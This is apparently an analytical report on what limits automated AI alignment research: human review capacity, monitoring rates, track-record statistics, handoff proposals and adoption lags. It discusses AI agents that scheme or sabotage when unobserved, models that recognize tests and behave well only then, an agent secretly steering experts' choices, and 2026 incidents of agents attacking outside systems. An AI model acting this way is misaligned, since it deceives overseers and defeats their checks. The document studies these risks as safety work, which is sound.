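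Großmann (2026), in *AI alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient*, doubts that any of this can produce a guarantee. He cites mathematical results showing that a finite number of observations can't, in general, certify that a system meets a given standard in an unlimited range of situations. These are worst-case results, and he accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. The results don't rule out a well-calibrated probability, which is all an overall safety assessment has to provide, but adding researchers or years wouldn't turn that probability into a certainty.

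### Using AI to help people check

Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. One method divides a large question into smaller ones that people can answer. Another is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person may need to judge only the one step on which they disagree. AI can do most of this work, and many debates can run in parallel.

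Bowkis and colleagues doubt that present methods can handle an overall safety assessment. Even when it is split into smaller questions, some of them stay fuzzy. One might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows about Agent N+1, which experts may dispute as much as the original question. Combining the answers is also hard, because debate suits deductive arguments, which fail if one step is false, while a safety assessment combines probabilities that share hidden errors.

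Carlsmith thinks that even a huge team of untrained online workers would struggle to judge new research in string theory, no matter how finely the work was divided. He also mentions a 2020 experiment by the research organization Ought, in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than having one person do them. But the string theory comparison may be too pessimistic for alignment, because the first goal is to judge work at the level of top human experts, and the judges would be experts themselves.

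Bowkis and colleagues also propose what they call compactification, which would leave people with fewer papers to check and fewer correlations to consider. An agent would periodically write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the new papers would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. Nobody has yet shown that this works. The score would also measure only how faithfully the new papers reflect the originals, so if the originals shared a false assumption, a good summary would repeat it.

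### What each check has to wait for

Most of these methods need a lot of labor, which AI can supply. They differ in what they need besides.

| Way of checking | What AI labor can speed up | What still takes calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a proof by computer | Nearly all of it | Agreeing on what to prove |
| Repeating an experiment on existing models | Writing code, running copies side by side | The training runs |
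| Debate, or dividing up a question | The arguments and most of the small judgements | People's decisions on the remaining ones |
| Testing oversight methods on questions with known answers | Nearly all of it | Rounds that depend on earlier results |
| Compressing a body of research | Writing and scoring the short version | People reading it |
| Testing whether a method works on a stronger model | Preparing the tests | Building that model |
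| Learning from failures in use | Diagnosis and repair | The failures themselves |

The delays in the last two rows are the hardest to shorten. For example, some failures appear only after months of use. More labor can't shorten those months, although agents can search for some of these failures in simulated settings.

Carlsmith suggests replacing some of this waiting with computing. A developer could train a model only on text from before a chosen date and ask it to forecast later events whose outcomes are already known. Researchers could then check, without waiting years, whether an oversight method helps people recognize the better forecasts. The separate training run would be expensive. The method also works only for questions whose answers are already known, and people have never overseen a superintelligence.

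## How fast people can understand and decide

A correct result can't make a model safer until the people responsible for the model understand the result well enough to act on it. The five-round project on why a model deceives people in long tasks needs 20 days of training runs, even with unlimited chips and infinitely fast agents. If a research lead has to read the results of each round and approve what comes next, and takes a day each time, the project lasts 25 days. If she takes a week each time, it lasts 55 days, and her reviews take longer than all the training runs combined.

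A company can hire more reviewers and give each of them different results to review, so that part of human attention is parallel labor. But someone who decides about a whole model has to understand the results together, and dividing the work among ten colleagues won't give her that understanding in a tenth of the time.

### What people still do

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, uses the word "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research from employees to AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide it into three components:

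1. Execution covers tasks such as writing research code and generating training data.
2. Review means checking the agents' work and watching for misbehavior.
3. Decision-making means choosing what to study and authorizing steps that would be hard to reverse, such as deploying a model.

AI has taken over more of the execution than of any other part of the work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. AI systems also do most of the review, and people look at a small selection. People still set the broad directions and make the largest decisions.

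People's attention is already scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the company's research organizations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The six-to-one figure excludes groups of agents that run fully autonomously, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* notes. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

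Pistillo and colleagues also cite the same study's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. According to *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026), this figure covers only interactive sessions, so it doesn't apply to agents working on their own. At that rate, a ten-hour session would contain eight hours of waiting and two of work. If all the waiting delayed the work, an infinitely fast Claude would save two hours, while people who answered twice as fast would save four.

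But a waiting session may delay nothing, since an employee can leave one open while she eats lunch or works with another agent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. We can tell from the 80% that people's replies are scarce compared with the agents' capacity for work, but not how much sooner a project would end if people replied faster.

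### When output grows and attention does not

Suppose a team can evaluate r results a week on average, and agents produce a results a week. In the simplest model of a queue, where results arrive at random and take randomly varying times to evaluate, the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its evaluation is

W = 1/(r − a) weeks.

With r = 10, the average delay is a fifth of a week if five results arrive each week, one week if nine arrive and ten weeks if 9.9 arrive. The 10% increase from 9 to 9.9 results makes the delay ten times as long. If ten or more arrive, the backlog grows without limit. The team then has to ignore some results, spend less time on each, find more evaluators or let AI do the evaluating.

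In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the last month, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

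| Measure | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, or 1.1-fold per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

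The visible quality of the code did not fall. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, and a bug fix was no more likely than a new feature to follow a change written by AI. He and colleagues warn that these measures cover a short period and miss hidden defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied a single company in very favorable conditions, where developers chose when to start using AI. With strict controls for company-wide trends, they attribute a 1.46-fold increase in output to AI, rather than a doubling.

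An ordinary software company can leave some code unread because customers complain when a program breaks, but an AI developer that relies on an unread safety result may get no such warning if the result is wrong.

### How much monitoring people see

AI companies also use AI to watch their internal agents for misbehavior. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of one agent's work) a week, and people read about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and, by Pistillo and colleagues' estimate, one in every one to two million transcripts overall. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. OpenAI's reports imply that its monitors pass on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions for review.

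Such low rates would be reasonable if the monitors reliably picked out the cases that matter. Most transcripts are probably harmless, and reading more of them would take people away from other safety work. But AI systems filter and summarize Anthropic's flagged transcripts before anyone reads them, and the company has not extensively tested the summarizing or the human review. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of human reviewers at any AI company. They propose planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray displays.

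They also worry about sudden surges. At 50 transcripts a week, a backlog of 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, though they accept that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A faster monitor would have made little difference.

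### Why the last human steps come under pressure

Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand over the remaining steps to AI as well. Suppose a research cycle has ten steps that each take people a day and would take AI almost no time. Automating the first step shortens the cycle from ten days to nine, which makes research 11% faster. Automating the ninth shortens it from two days to one, which doubles the speed. By Amdahl's law, saving a day speeds up research more when the cycle is shorter. The steps people still do become the bottleneck, and a company that keeps people on them forgoes a larger speedup each time it automates another step. Competition adds to the pressure to automate because companies think an early lead could compound.

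The incentive to remove people from decisions depends on how much time it saves. If a training run takes 60 days and a committee needs one day to approve it, removing the committee saves less than 2% of the time. If an agent works for an hour and then waits an hour for a researcher to choose the next experiment, removing her doubles the speed. The pressure should therefore be strongest on small, frequent choices and weaker on rare ones, such as whether to release a model. That is somewhat reassuring, but a committee would then be approving the outcome of thousands of small choices that no person had made.

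People can also keep the formal right to decide but lose most of their influence over the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study of how AI agents affect experts' research judgement. In 86% of cases, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favor. Ordinary research assistants presumably don't try to steer people this way, and Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen the same options with a neutral agent. Still, the figure is a reason to doubt that quick human approval is much of a check when an agent has prepared the options.

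### Whether people have to understand the results

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless. A researcher who doesn't follow what an agent did is less likely to notice that it cheated on a test, or that she gave it the wrong instructions. If either problem affects how a model is trained, fixing it can require retraining the model. The three researchers expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does.

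People already seem to understand less of the work they do with AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days "everything breaks" and they have no idea what they've been doing, and the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without being significantly faster on average. The effect may be smaller for experts reviewing work in their own field.

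The counterargument is that people often rely on knowledge that only others have. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, and programmers rarely read the machine code their compilers produce. The philosopher John Hardwig made the general case in 1985, using a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. He concluded that it can be rational to believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even when the believer can't assess those reasons. If this is right, a company's leaders could rely on AI researchers in the same way, and requiring the leaders to understand everything would waste the time that automation saves.

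Complete understanding is in any case out of reach. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text OpenAI's agents generated while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Divided among the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025, it would still take six years or more. Most of the text was presumably failed attempts, so nobody has to read all of it, but someone has to decide which parts matter, and at that scale another AI usually does this.

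Bodkin and colleagues answer part of the counterargument. Some jobs, such as operating a nuclear reactor, do require certified knowledge, but reactors are built on well-understood principles, and nobody understands neural networks to that degree. Patients also trust surgeons to operate, not to judge whether surgeons can be trusted, whereas a company that asks an AI whether its successor is safe may be asking a system with the same hidden faults. And there are people who understand each part of a compiler or an airliner, but if AI both does the research and reviews it, there may be nobody who understands it.

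The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Bodkin and colleagues don't ask every leader to understand everything. Their proposal lets people rely on one another, but not on AI alone for the most important parts. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the team responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team couldn't use AI during the meeting. Between them, its members would have to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and how they did the work, and be familiar with the main findings. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows. If they failed, work on that contribution and any release that depends on it would stop until they could pass.

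The audits would take little calendar time, because auditors would examine only a sample. If a team doesn't understand a fifth of its contributions, ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one of these, however much the team produces. But if only one contribution in a thousand has a serious flaw, ten audits have a 1% chance of picking it. Sampling can keep researchers in the habit of understanding their work, but developers need another method to catch rare, dangerous errors.

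### Whether institutions are the main limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises similar doubts about the plan to automate alignment research. What it calls the "big" version of the plan assumes that the intelligence of AI models is what limits alignment research, so research will speed up as models become more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper calls this a critical error and argues that progress depends on institutional capacity and that structural barriers are the main bottleneck.

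The company that He and colleagues studied offers some support. Its developers had unlimited use of AI tools, yet the company took ten months to nearly double its output. A developer's output rose by only about 12% at first and reached about twice its pre-AI level after nine months of using the tools. An alignment team that needed nine months to learn to work with its agents would use up most or all of the critical period. The inherited code mattered too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. However, models improved over the nine months, and He and colleagues can't separate the effect of better models from that of better habits. Anthropic also seems to have adapted faster, since its engineers each made about five times as many code changes in May 2026 as in December 2025.

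The position paper's claim is less convincing for research without clear measures of success. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had unused budget and did not have to wait for a committee, yet they still wrote papers that reviewers rejected. The models' abilities limit such work at least as much as the institutions around them do. The claim is much stronger for tasks with clear measures of success, where agents already do well, because people now have more good output than they can absorb.

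If institutions are a large part of the problem, companies can act before the critical period begins to reduce some of the delay, and they don't need a more advanced model to do so. The easiest step is to write down which decisions AI may never make. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. Settling this in advance avoids weeks of argument during the critical period, when time may be short. Companies can also plant flaws in work under review now to learn how much their reviewers miss, and let auditors practice on today's research, where mistakes do less harm.

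Training reviewers takes longer, because people usually learn to judge research by doing it for years. AI is also taking over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, according to NDTV, although the company has been growing fast. If the critical period comes within a year or two, this will hardly matter, because today's juniors would not be ready in time anyway. If it comes later, or if governments slow AI development to allow more safety work, the companies may have the extra years but too few people who can judge what the agents produce.

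## Building a track record before trusting automated researchers

A company with too few people to judge its agents' work could judge the agents by their track record instead. Companies already treat human researchers this way. A research lead doesn't recheck every experiment by a colleague who has produced sound results for ten years. A model that finished training last week has no track record, so its developer has to decide how much of one to build before relying on the model.

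### What a clean record proves

If an agent makes a serious error on a share p of its tasks, and the errors are independent, the probability that it completes n tasks without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". After 3,000 tasks without a serious error, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. A single error among the 3,000 raises this upper limit to about 0.16%.

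The tasks can run side by side. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale. But a thousand cars would take 15 months, and 10,000 would take less than seven weeks.

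AI agents are much cheaper to copy than cars. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The table shows how long a fleet of that size would take to build a clean record.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | If each task takes an hour | If each task takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 hour | 1 month |
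| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 hours | 10 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 6 weeks | 83 years |

No number of agents can produce a record of month-long projects in less than a month.

A fleet also uses up its record as fast as it builds it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should put the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing at

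t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance of a second clean period as long as the first is therefore 50%. A fleet that has worked for 100 clean hours has about a 1% chance of getting through the next year without a failure. Adding agents doesn't improve these odds if the developer also uses the larger fleet afterwards, because the fleet then does more work in both periods. These odds matter most for failures so severe that even one is unacceptable.

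It would help to have good reasons to expect reliability, but Littlewood and Strigini warn against relying on them. Someone who sees no failures in a thousand hours of testing and then claims an even chance that the program will run a million hours without failure must have almost believed that before the test began.

### Failures that parallel trials miss

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft, which are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They thought that cost would rarely allow testing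 more than ten copies. By the same arithmetic, a million copies of an AI agent would run for about 14 months on average before the first failure.

Running many copies of an automated researcher doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that two decades of faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible, and that the main doubts were now whether engineers could trust the simulated environment and the "oracle", the means of telling right answers from wrong ones. Alignment research has a weak oracle. If checkers notice only a share d of serious errors, finding none in n tasks puts the error rate below 3/(dn). With d at 10%, 3,000 such tasks rule out only error rates above 1%.

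The errors may also have a common cause. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Copies of one AI model have much more in common than 27 programs written by different people, so they may share errors, as ten papers resting on one assumption would.

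Testing may not reveal that failures are dependent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two given versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A developer whose agents check one another's work would see the same clean record whether or not the agents' failures were independent.

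The conditions in which an agent builds its track record also matter. An agent that would sabotage research only when it had a real chance of succeeding could perfectly complete 3,000 small tasks that offered no such chance. The developer would have a large sample of tasks, but all from one model in one kind of situation. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use a program's test results in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

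Some outcomes also take too long to appear. An error in an agent's advice about aligning a much stronger model may show up only after somebody builds that model. If such outcomes take a year to appear and the developer replaces its agents every few months, each agent is replaced before anyone knows whether its advice was good. The current model therefore never has a track record on these questions, however many copies are running.

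### When a new model replaces the old one

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini on the RAND calculation's assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. AI companies change both by releasing new models every few months and giving them longer and harder work.

Evidence gathered while a model is in use can support a claim that it is safe, but a newer model may be released in the meantime. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. It accepted the conclusion anyway because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release in February. METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had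 automated research in any key field. But by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.7. The evidence also concerned what Opus 4.6 could not do, so it is of little help in judging whether a more able model can be trusted.

A developer could claim a record for its training method instead, with each new model as one trial. For someone who starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance of success after n successes in n trials as

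(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After five good models in a row, the sixth has an 86% chance of being good. Reaching 99% takes 98 good models, or more than 16 years at one every two months. Extra agents would not help much, because each trial is a whole generation of models. Littlewood and Strigini call the assumptions behind the formula for these estimates probably optimistic, because it treats every new product as similar to the earlier ones and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The National Academies, which advise the US government, warn that even an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software.

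In other branches of engineering, designers preserve trust in a design by changing little at a time. They replace the part that failed most often, test the new part and keep the rest. A developer that trains a new network from scratch changes all of it at once, so no tested part remains. Smaller updates to an existing model may keep more of its track record relevant, although they too can change its behavior unexpectedly.

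Tests of a new model can show how much trust in the old one should carry over to it. A developer might think there is a 90% chance that the new model has the old one's error rate of 0.1%, and a 10% chance that its rate is 5%. If the new model then completed a hundred tasks without error, the 10% chance would fall to less than 0.1%. If the higher rate were 1% instead of 5%, the same result would lower its probability only to about 4%. An old record can thus save much of the testing needed to rule out a large decline, provided that the tests reveal the new model's faults.

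Developers could also keep older models in the jobs that need the most trust. Littlewood and Strigini mention space missions that used relatively old computers, partly because certifying new ones took so long. An older model with a good record could monitor newer, more capable ones, at least until they can fool it.

### Faster ways to build a record

Researchers can test a model by rerunning past work, which they can't do with a human colleague. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes testing agents on research that people finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. Researchers could give an agent the notes, drafts and code from the middle of such a project and compare its next steps with what the humans did. They would already know how the project turned out, so they wouldn't have to wait.

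Such projects are limited in number, since a model with a recent cutoff has only a few months of newer research to work on. Weaker models with earlier cutoffs have more, but the results describe a weaker model. Training a model only on older text, as Carlsmith suggests for forecasting, would make it possible to test the model on years of later research, but it is so expensive that a developer could do it only a few times. The track record would also be for a specially trained version of the model the company will use.

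An agent can build a track record faster by forecasting. Before each experiment, it states how likely it thinks each result is, and the developer then compares these forecasts with the results. About 400 forecasts made at 90% confidence would show, to within three percentage points, how often such forecasts come true. Thousands of short experiments could run at once, so a developer could learn in days whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. A safety assessment needs well-calibrated confidence, but it also needs good evidence about the model being assessed. An agent might predict the results of honesty tests perfectly, but its forecasts would be poor evidence of a model's honesty if the tests measure honesty badly.

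A third method is to widen an agent's authority gradually. It might start with a one-day task and receive a task twice as long after each success. The ninth task would take 256 days, and the whole sequence would take 511 days because the tasks must be done in order. An agent that worked ten times as fast, with no other delays, would need about 51 days.

AI companies are already giving AI systems more authority faster than that schedule allows. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If that share grew at a steady percentage rate and the total amount of work stayed the same, about half of the work Claude had led by August was less than six weeks old. Few of those recent results can have been confirmed or refuted by later work.

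### Clymer's proposal for passing responsibility to AI

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, is one of the most detailed proposals for deciding when an AI has earned enough trust. It concerns the point at which agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. Clymer compares handing over to agents with keeping people in charge. Handing over could be safer, because people leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention.

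Clymer sets two conditions. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the work requires, and they must be at least as trustworthy. He expects the first to be fairly easy to check, through months of use inside the company and tests on research missing from the training data. The second is harder. He calls an agent trustworthy if its behavior in tests represents its behavior in real use in every way that matters for safety. He offers four arguments that a developer could combine:

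1. The agents are not faking good behavior, and they will keep testing one another as their work becomes harder.
2. Automatic checks would stop them from causing harm even if some were misaligned.
3. Agents under close human supervision have already done years' worth of research on whether to hand over, and more supervised research would hardly change the answer.
4. The agents have incentives to behave as safely as people would, such as a promised share of the benefits.

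His first argument addresses the lack of a long record. Nobody can test an agent in advance on a task that contains years of work, so he would use tests to justify only the agent's first steps. The agents would then devise slightly harder tests for one another, and the testing would keep pace with the work. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the center after a small push but falls out after a large one. He doesn't know whether the comparison holds for AI. The argument also depends on agents going wrong in different circumstances. If they are all copies, one persuasive bad idea could spread to all of them.

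In the discussion, Clymer imagined many copies of an agent that can do three months of a researcher's work together building an agent that can do six months' worth. One commenter replied that many computations can't be sped up much by working in parallel, and that copies working in turn would lose information at every handover. Clymer conceded that this version was probably far from the best and said he had chosen it because it was easy to discuss.

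Another objection is that a developer who finds signs of scheming and trains the model until they disappear may have removed only the signs. A commenter suggested using the test only to accept or reject models, and training a new one by a different method after each rejection. If half of all training runs produce a schemer, and the test catches 90% of schemers and never rejects an honest model, a model that passes still has a 9% chance of being a schemer. The developer would need about two runs on average to get a model that passes. Each rejection requires another training run, and the new model starts without a track record.

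### When models recognize a test

Replays, forecasts and adversarial trials are all tests, and a misaligned model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends. Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognizing evaluations and changing their behavior. Standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus".

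If the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a share r of n trials, only the other (1 − r)n trials show how it would behave in real use. When it recognizes 99% of 3,000 trials, 30 are left, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 10% instead of 0.1%. When it recognizes all of them, a clean record is no evidence of alignment, because a misaligned model would also pass. Nobody knows r for current models. Leike's view that such awareness explained little of Anthropic's progress was about the models of 2025.

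This problem affects Clymer's trustworthiness condition more than the competence condition. A model can hardly fake the ability to reproduce years of research, although it could hide an ability it has. Good behavior is much easier to fake, so replays and forecasts provide far better evidence that an agent is competent than that it is trustworthy. Evidence from real work avoids part of the problem because the work isn't a test, but a patient schemer could still behave well until the stakes were high enough.

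### What the incidents of 2026 added

Pistillo and colleagues describe the year's events as the first real-world series of "bounded" losses of control, meaning incidents that could do great damage but people can still contain. They write that the incidents involved all the leading AI companies and all began with models the companies were using internally. Agents tried to break into government websites and other companies' systems.

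AI agents' work record is therefore no longer clean, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it. Because several companies had such incidents, the cause can't be a quirk of one model or one team. Failures may still be rare for each agent. If 30,000 agents had one serious incident a month between them, that would be one for every 2,500 years of an agent's work. A person with that record would seem extraordinarily reliable, but the company would still have 12 serious incidents a year.

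Large fleets also expose rare faults sooner. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Among 30,000 agents, a fault that rare would appear about every two months. The developer could then study and try to fix it, but only after it had occurred in real work. The fix would need its own track record, since it might introduce a new fault.

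### Whether a record needs calendar time

Clymer thinks AI speed makes up for much of the missing time. Agents that work ten times as fast as people could do about five years of research in six months, and he expects them to do most of the work of making still stronger systems safe. Developers can also copy a model, log everything it does and give it the same problem a thousand times. People need years to earn trust partly because nobody can do this with them.

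The other side relies on experience with software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still saw limits to what anyone could credibly claim about a system before it had been in operation. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that nobody may be able to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until very many are on the road. Allowing them on the road early might make them safe sooner and save more lives overall, but a crash could cause enough anger to halt the industry. An AI developer faces a similar choice, with greater potential harm, because the real work that would reveal a dangerous agent also gives it the chance to do damage.

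A long period of use doesn't by itself show that an automated researcher can be trusted. A model that spends a year on the same kind of task learns little about new situations, and its developer learns little about the model. Longer use helps when it exposes the model to conditions testers didn't anticipate, or when outcomes take time to appear and can't be sped up. For well-defined research tasks whose results arrive in hours, a few days of parallel trials may be enough. A track record of judging whether successors are safe takes longer to build, because each generation provides only one such decision and its outcome may not be known until much later.

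The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would work much better for building a track record on short tasks than on long projects. In 60 days, a fleet of 30,000 agents could complete 43 million one-hour tasks. Each agent could instead finish two month-long projects, but nobody would yet know how a year-long project turned out.

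## From a research result to a change in practice

The adoption lag is the time between a research result and a change in what developers or regulators do. People may not use a result even after they have checked it, understood it and come to trust the agents that produced it. The lag comes at the end of the critical path, so a company that automated all of its research would still have to wait for developers or regulators to act.

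Most studies of such delays come from medicine, where people often say that research takes 17 years on average to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for the evidence behind this figure. They found 23 papers that measured delays in health research, but few measured the same thing. Some measured from the date an ethics committee approved a study and others from the date a journal published it, and the end points ranged from first publication to a drug's approval. Only one paper followed results into use.

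Three studies arrived at 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that they measured different parts of the process. One of them added up estimates for separate stages, and allowing for the range of 6 to 13 years in one of those estimates makes the total 17 to 23 years. The time also varies widely between treatments. In newborn care, four successive generations of research papers took 13 years for one treatment and 21 for another.

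The length of a lag therefore depends on which events mark its start and end. An alignment result may have to go through up to five steps: publication, replication, engineering into a production model, a change of company policy, and a change of law or technical standard.

### What each step waits for

A company can use its own unpublished results, but other companies, auditors and regulators can't. Researchers cause much of the delay before publication. In one set of American AIDS trials that Morris and colleagues list, researchers typically took 1.4 years to submit a paper after a trial ended, and journals took another 0.8 years to publish it. AI researchers usually post their papers online without waiting for a journal, and an agent can draft a paper in hours, so AI labor could cut the time from result to publication to days.

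Published tests of AI models have nevertheless fallen further behind the newest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 5,775 studies and measures the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 in mid-2026. Some of the rise is automatic, because people keep testing models that are no longer updated, and those models get older. Slow publication is only part of the cause. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found in *Frontier Lag* that the typical paper's models already trailed the best available one when the researchers ran their tests. Agents could cheaply rerun an evaluation on the newest model just before publication if someone asked them to.

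Replicating a result takes as long as the experiment has to run, plus the time needed to find out exactly what the first team did. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only about a fifth of full articles on reasoning models state whether the model's reasoning was switched on. Agents can do most of the work of repeating an experiment on a small model. A test on a company's production model is often the one that matters, but agents can't run it unless the company lets them. For example, the weak-to-strong method that gained nothing on Claude Sonnet 4 had looked good on a small model.

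Building a method into a production model takes time because the method has side effects, such as extra cost or refusals of harmless requests, and because it may have to wait for the next training run or release. AI already writes most of the code at some companies, but this shortens only part of the step. Finished work can also wait months to be released. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anybody knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The fix needed no further work, yet it reached users about eight months late.

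A company can change its policy in an afternoon, or it may never do so. AI agents can draft the new rule and estimate its costs, but the people in charge have to want the change. Changing a law or a standard takes longest, because legislatures meet on a fixed calendar, negotiators have to agree, and agencies have to hire people. Lawmakers also delay when new rules take effect so that companies can prepare.

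### Five results at AI developers

Developers' announcements give dates for a few cases. These cases are a biased sample, because a company is more likely to announce a method it has adopted than one it has ignored.

| Result | First publication | First documented use in a released model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | June 2017 | By January 2022 | Up to 4 years 7 months |
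| Splitting a model's activity into readable features | October 2023 | By September 2025 | Up to 2 years |
| Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs | January 2025 | May 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| Not training on the model's reasoning | March 2025 | September 2024 | Use came first |
| Training on human preferences can reward flattery | October 2023 | No release test by April 2025 | At least 18 months |

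Human feedback is the best-known case. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three co-authors showed that a program could learn to play video games and move simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI adapted the method to language models in 2019. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT, a model trained this way, the default for its business customers, some of whom had been testing versions for more than a year. The lag was about three and a half years to the first customer tests and almost five and a half to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the lag was a wait for better models. The language models of 2017 were too weak for instruction-following to be worth much, so there was no product to which more engineers could have applied the method.

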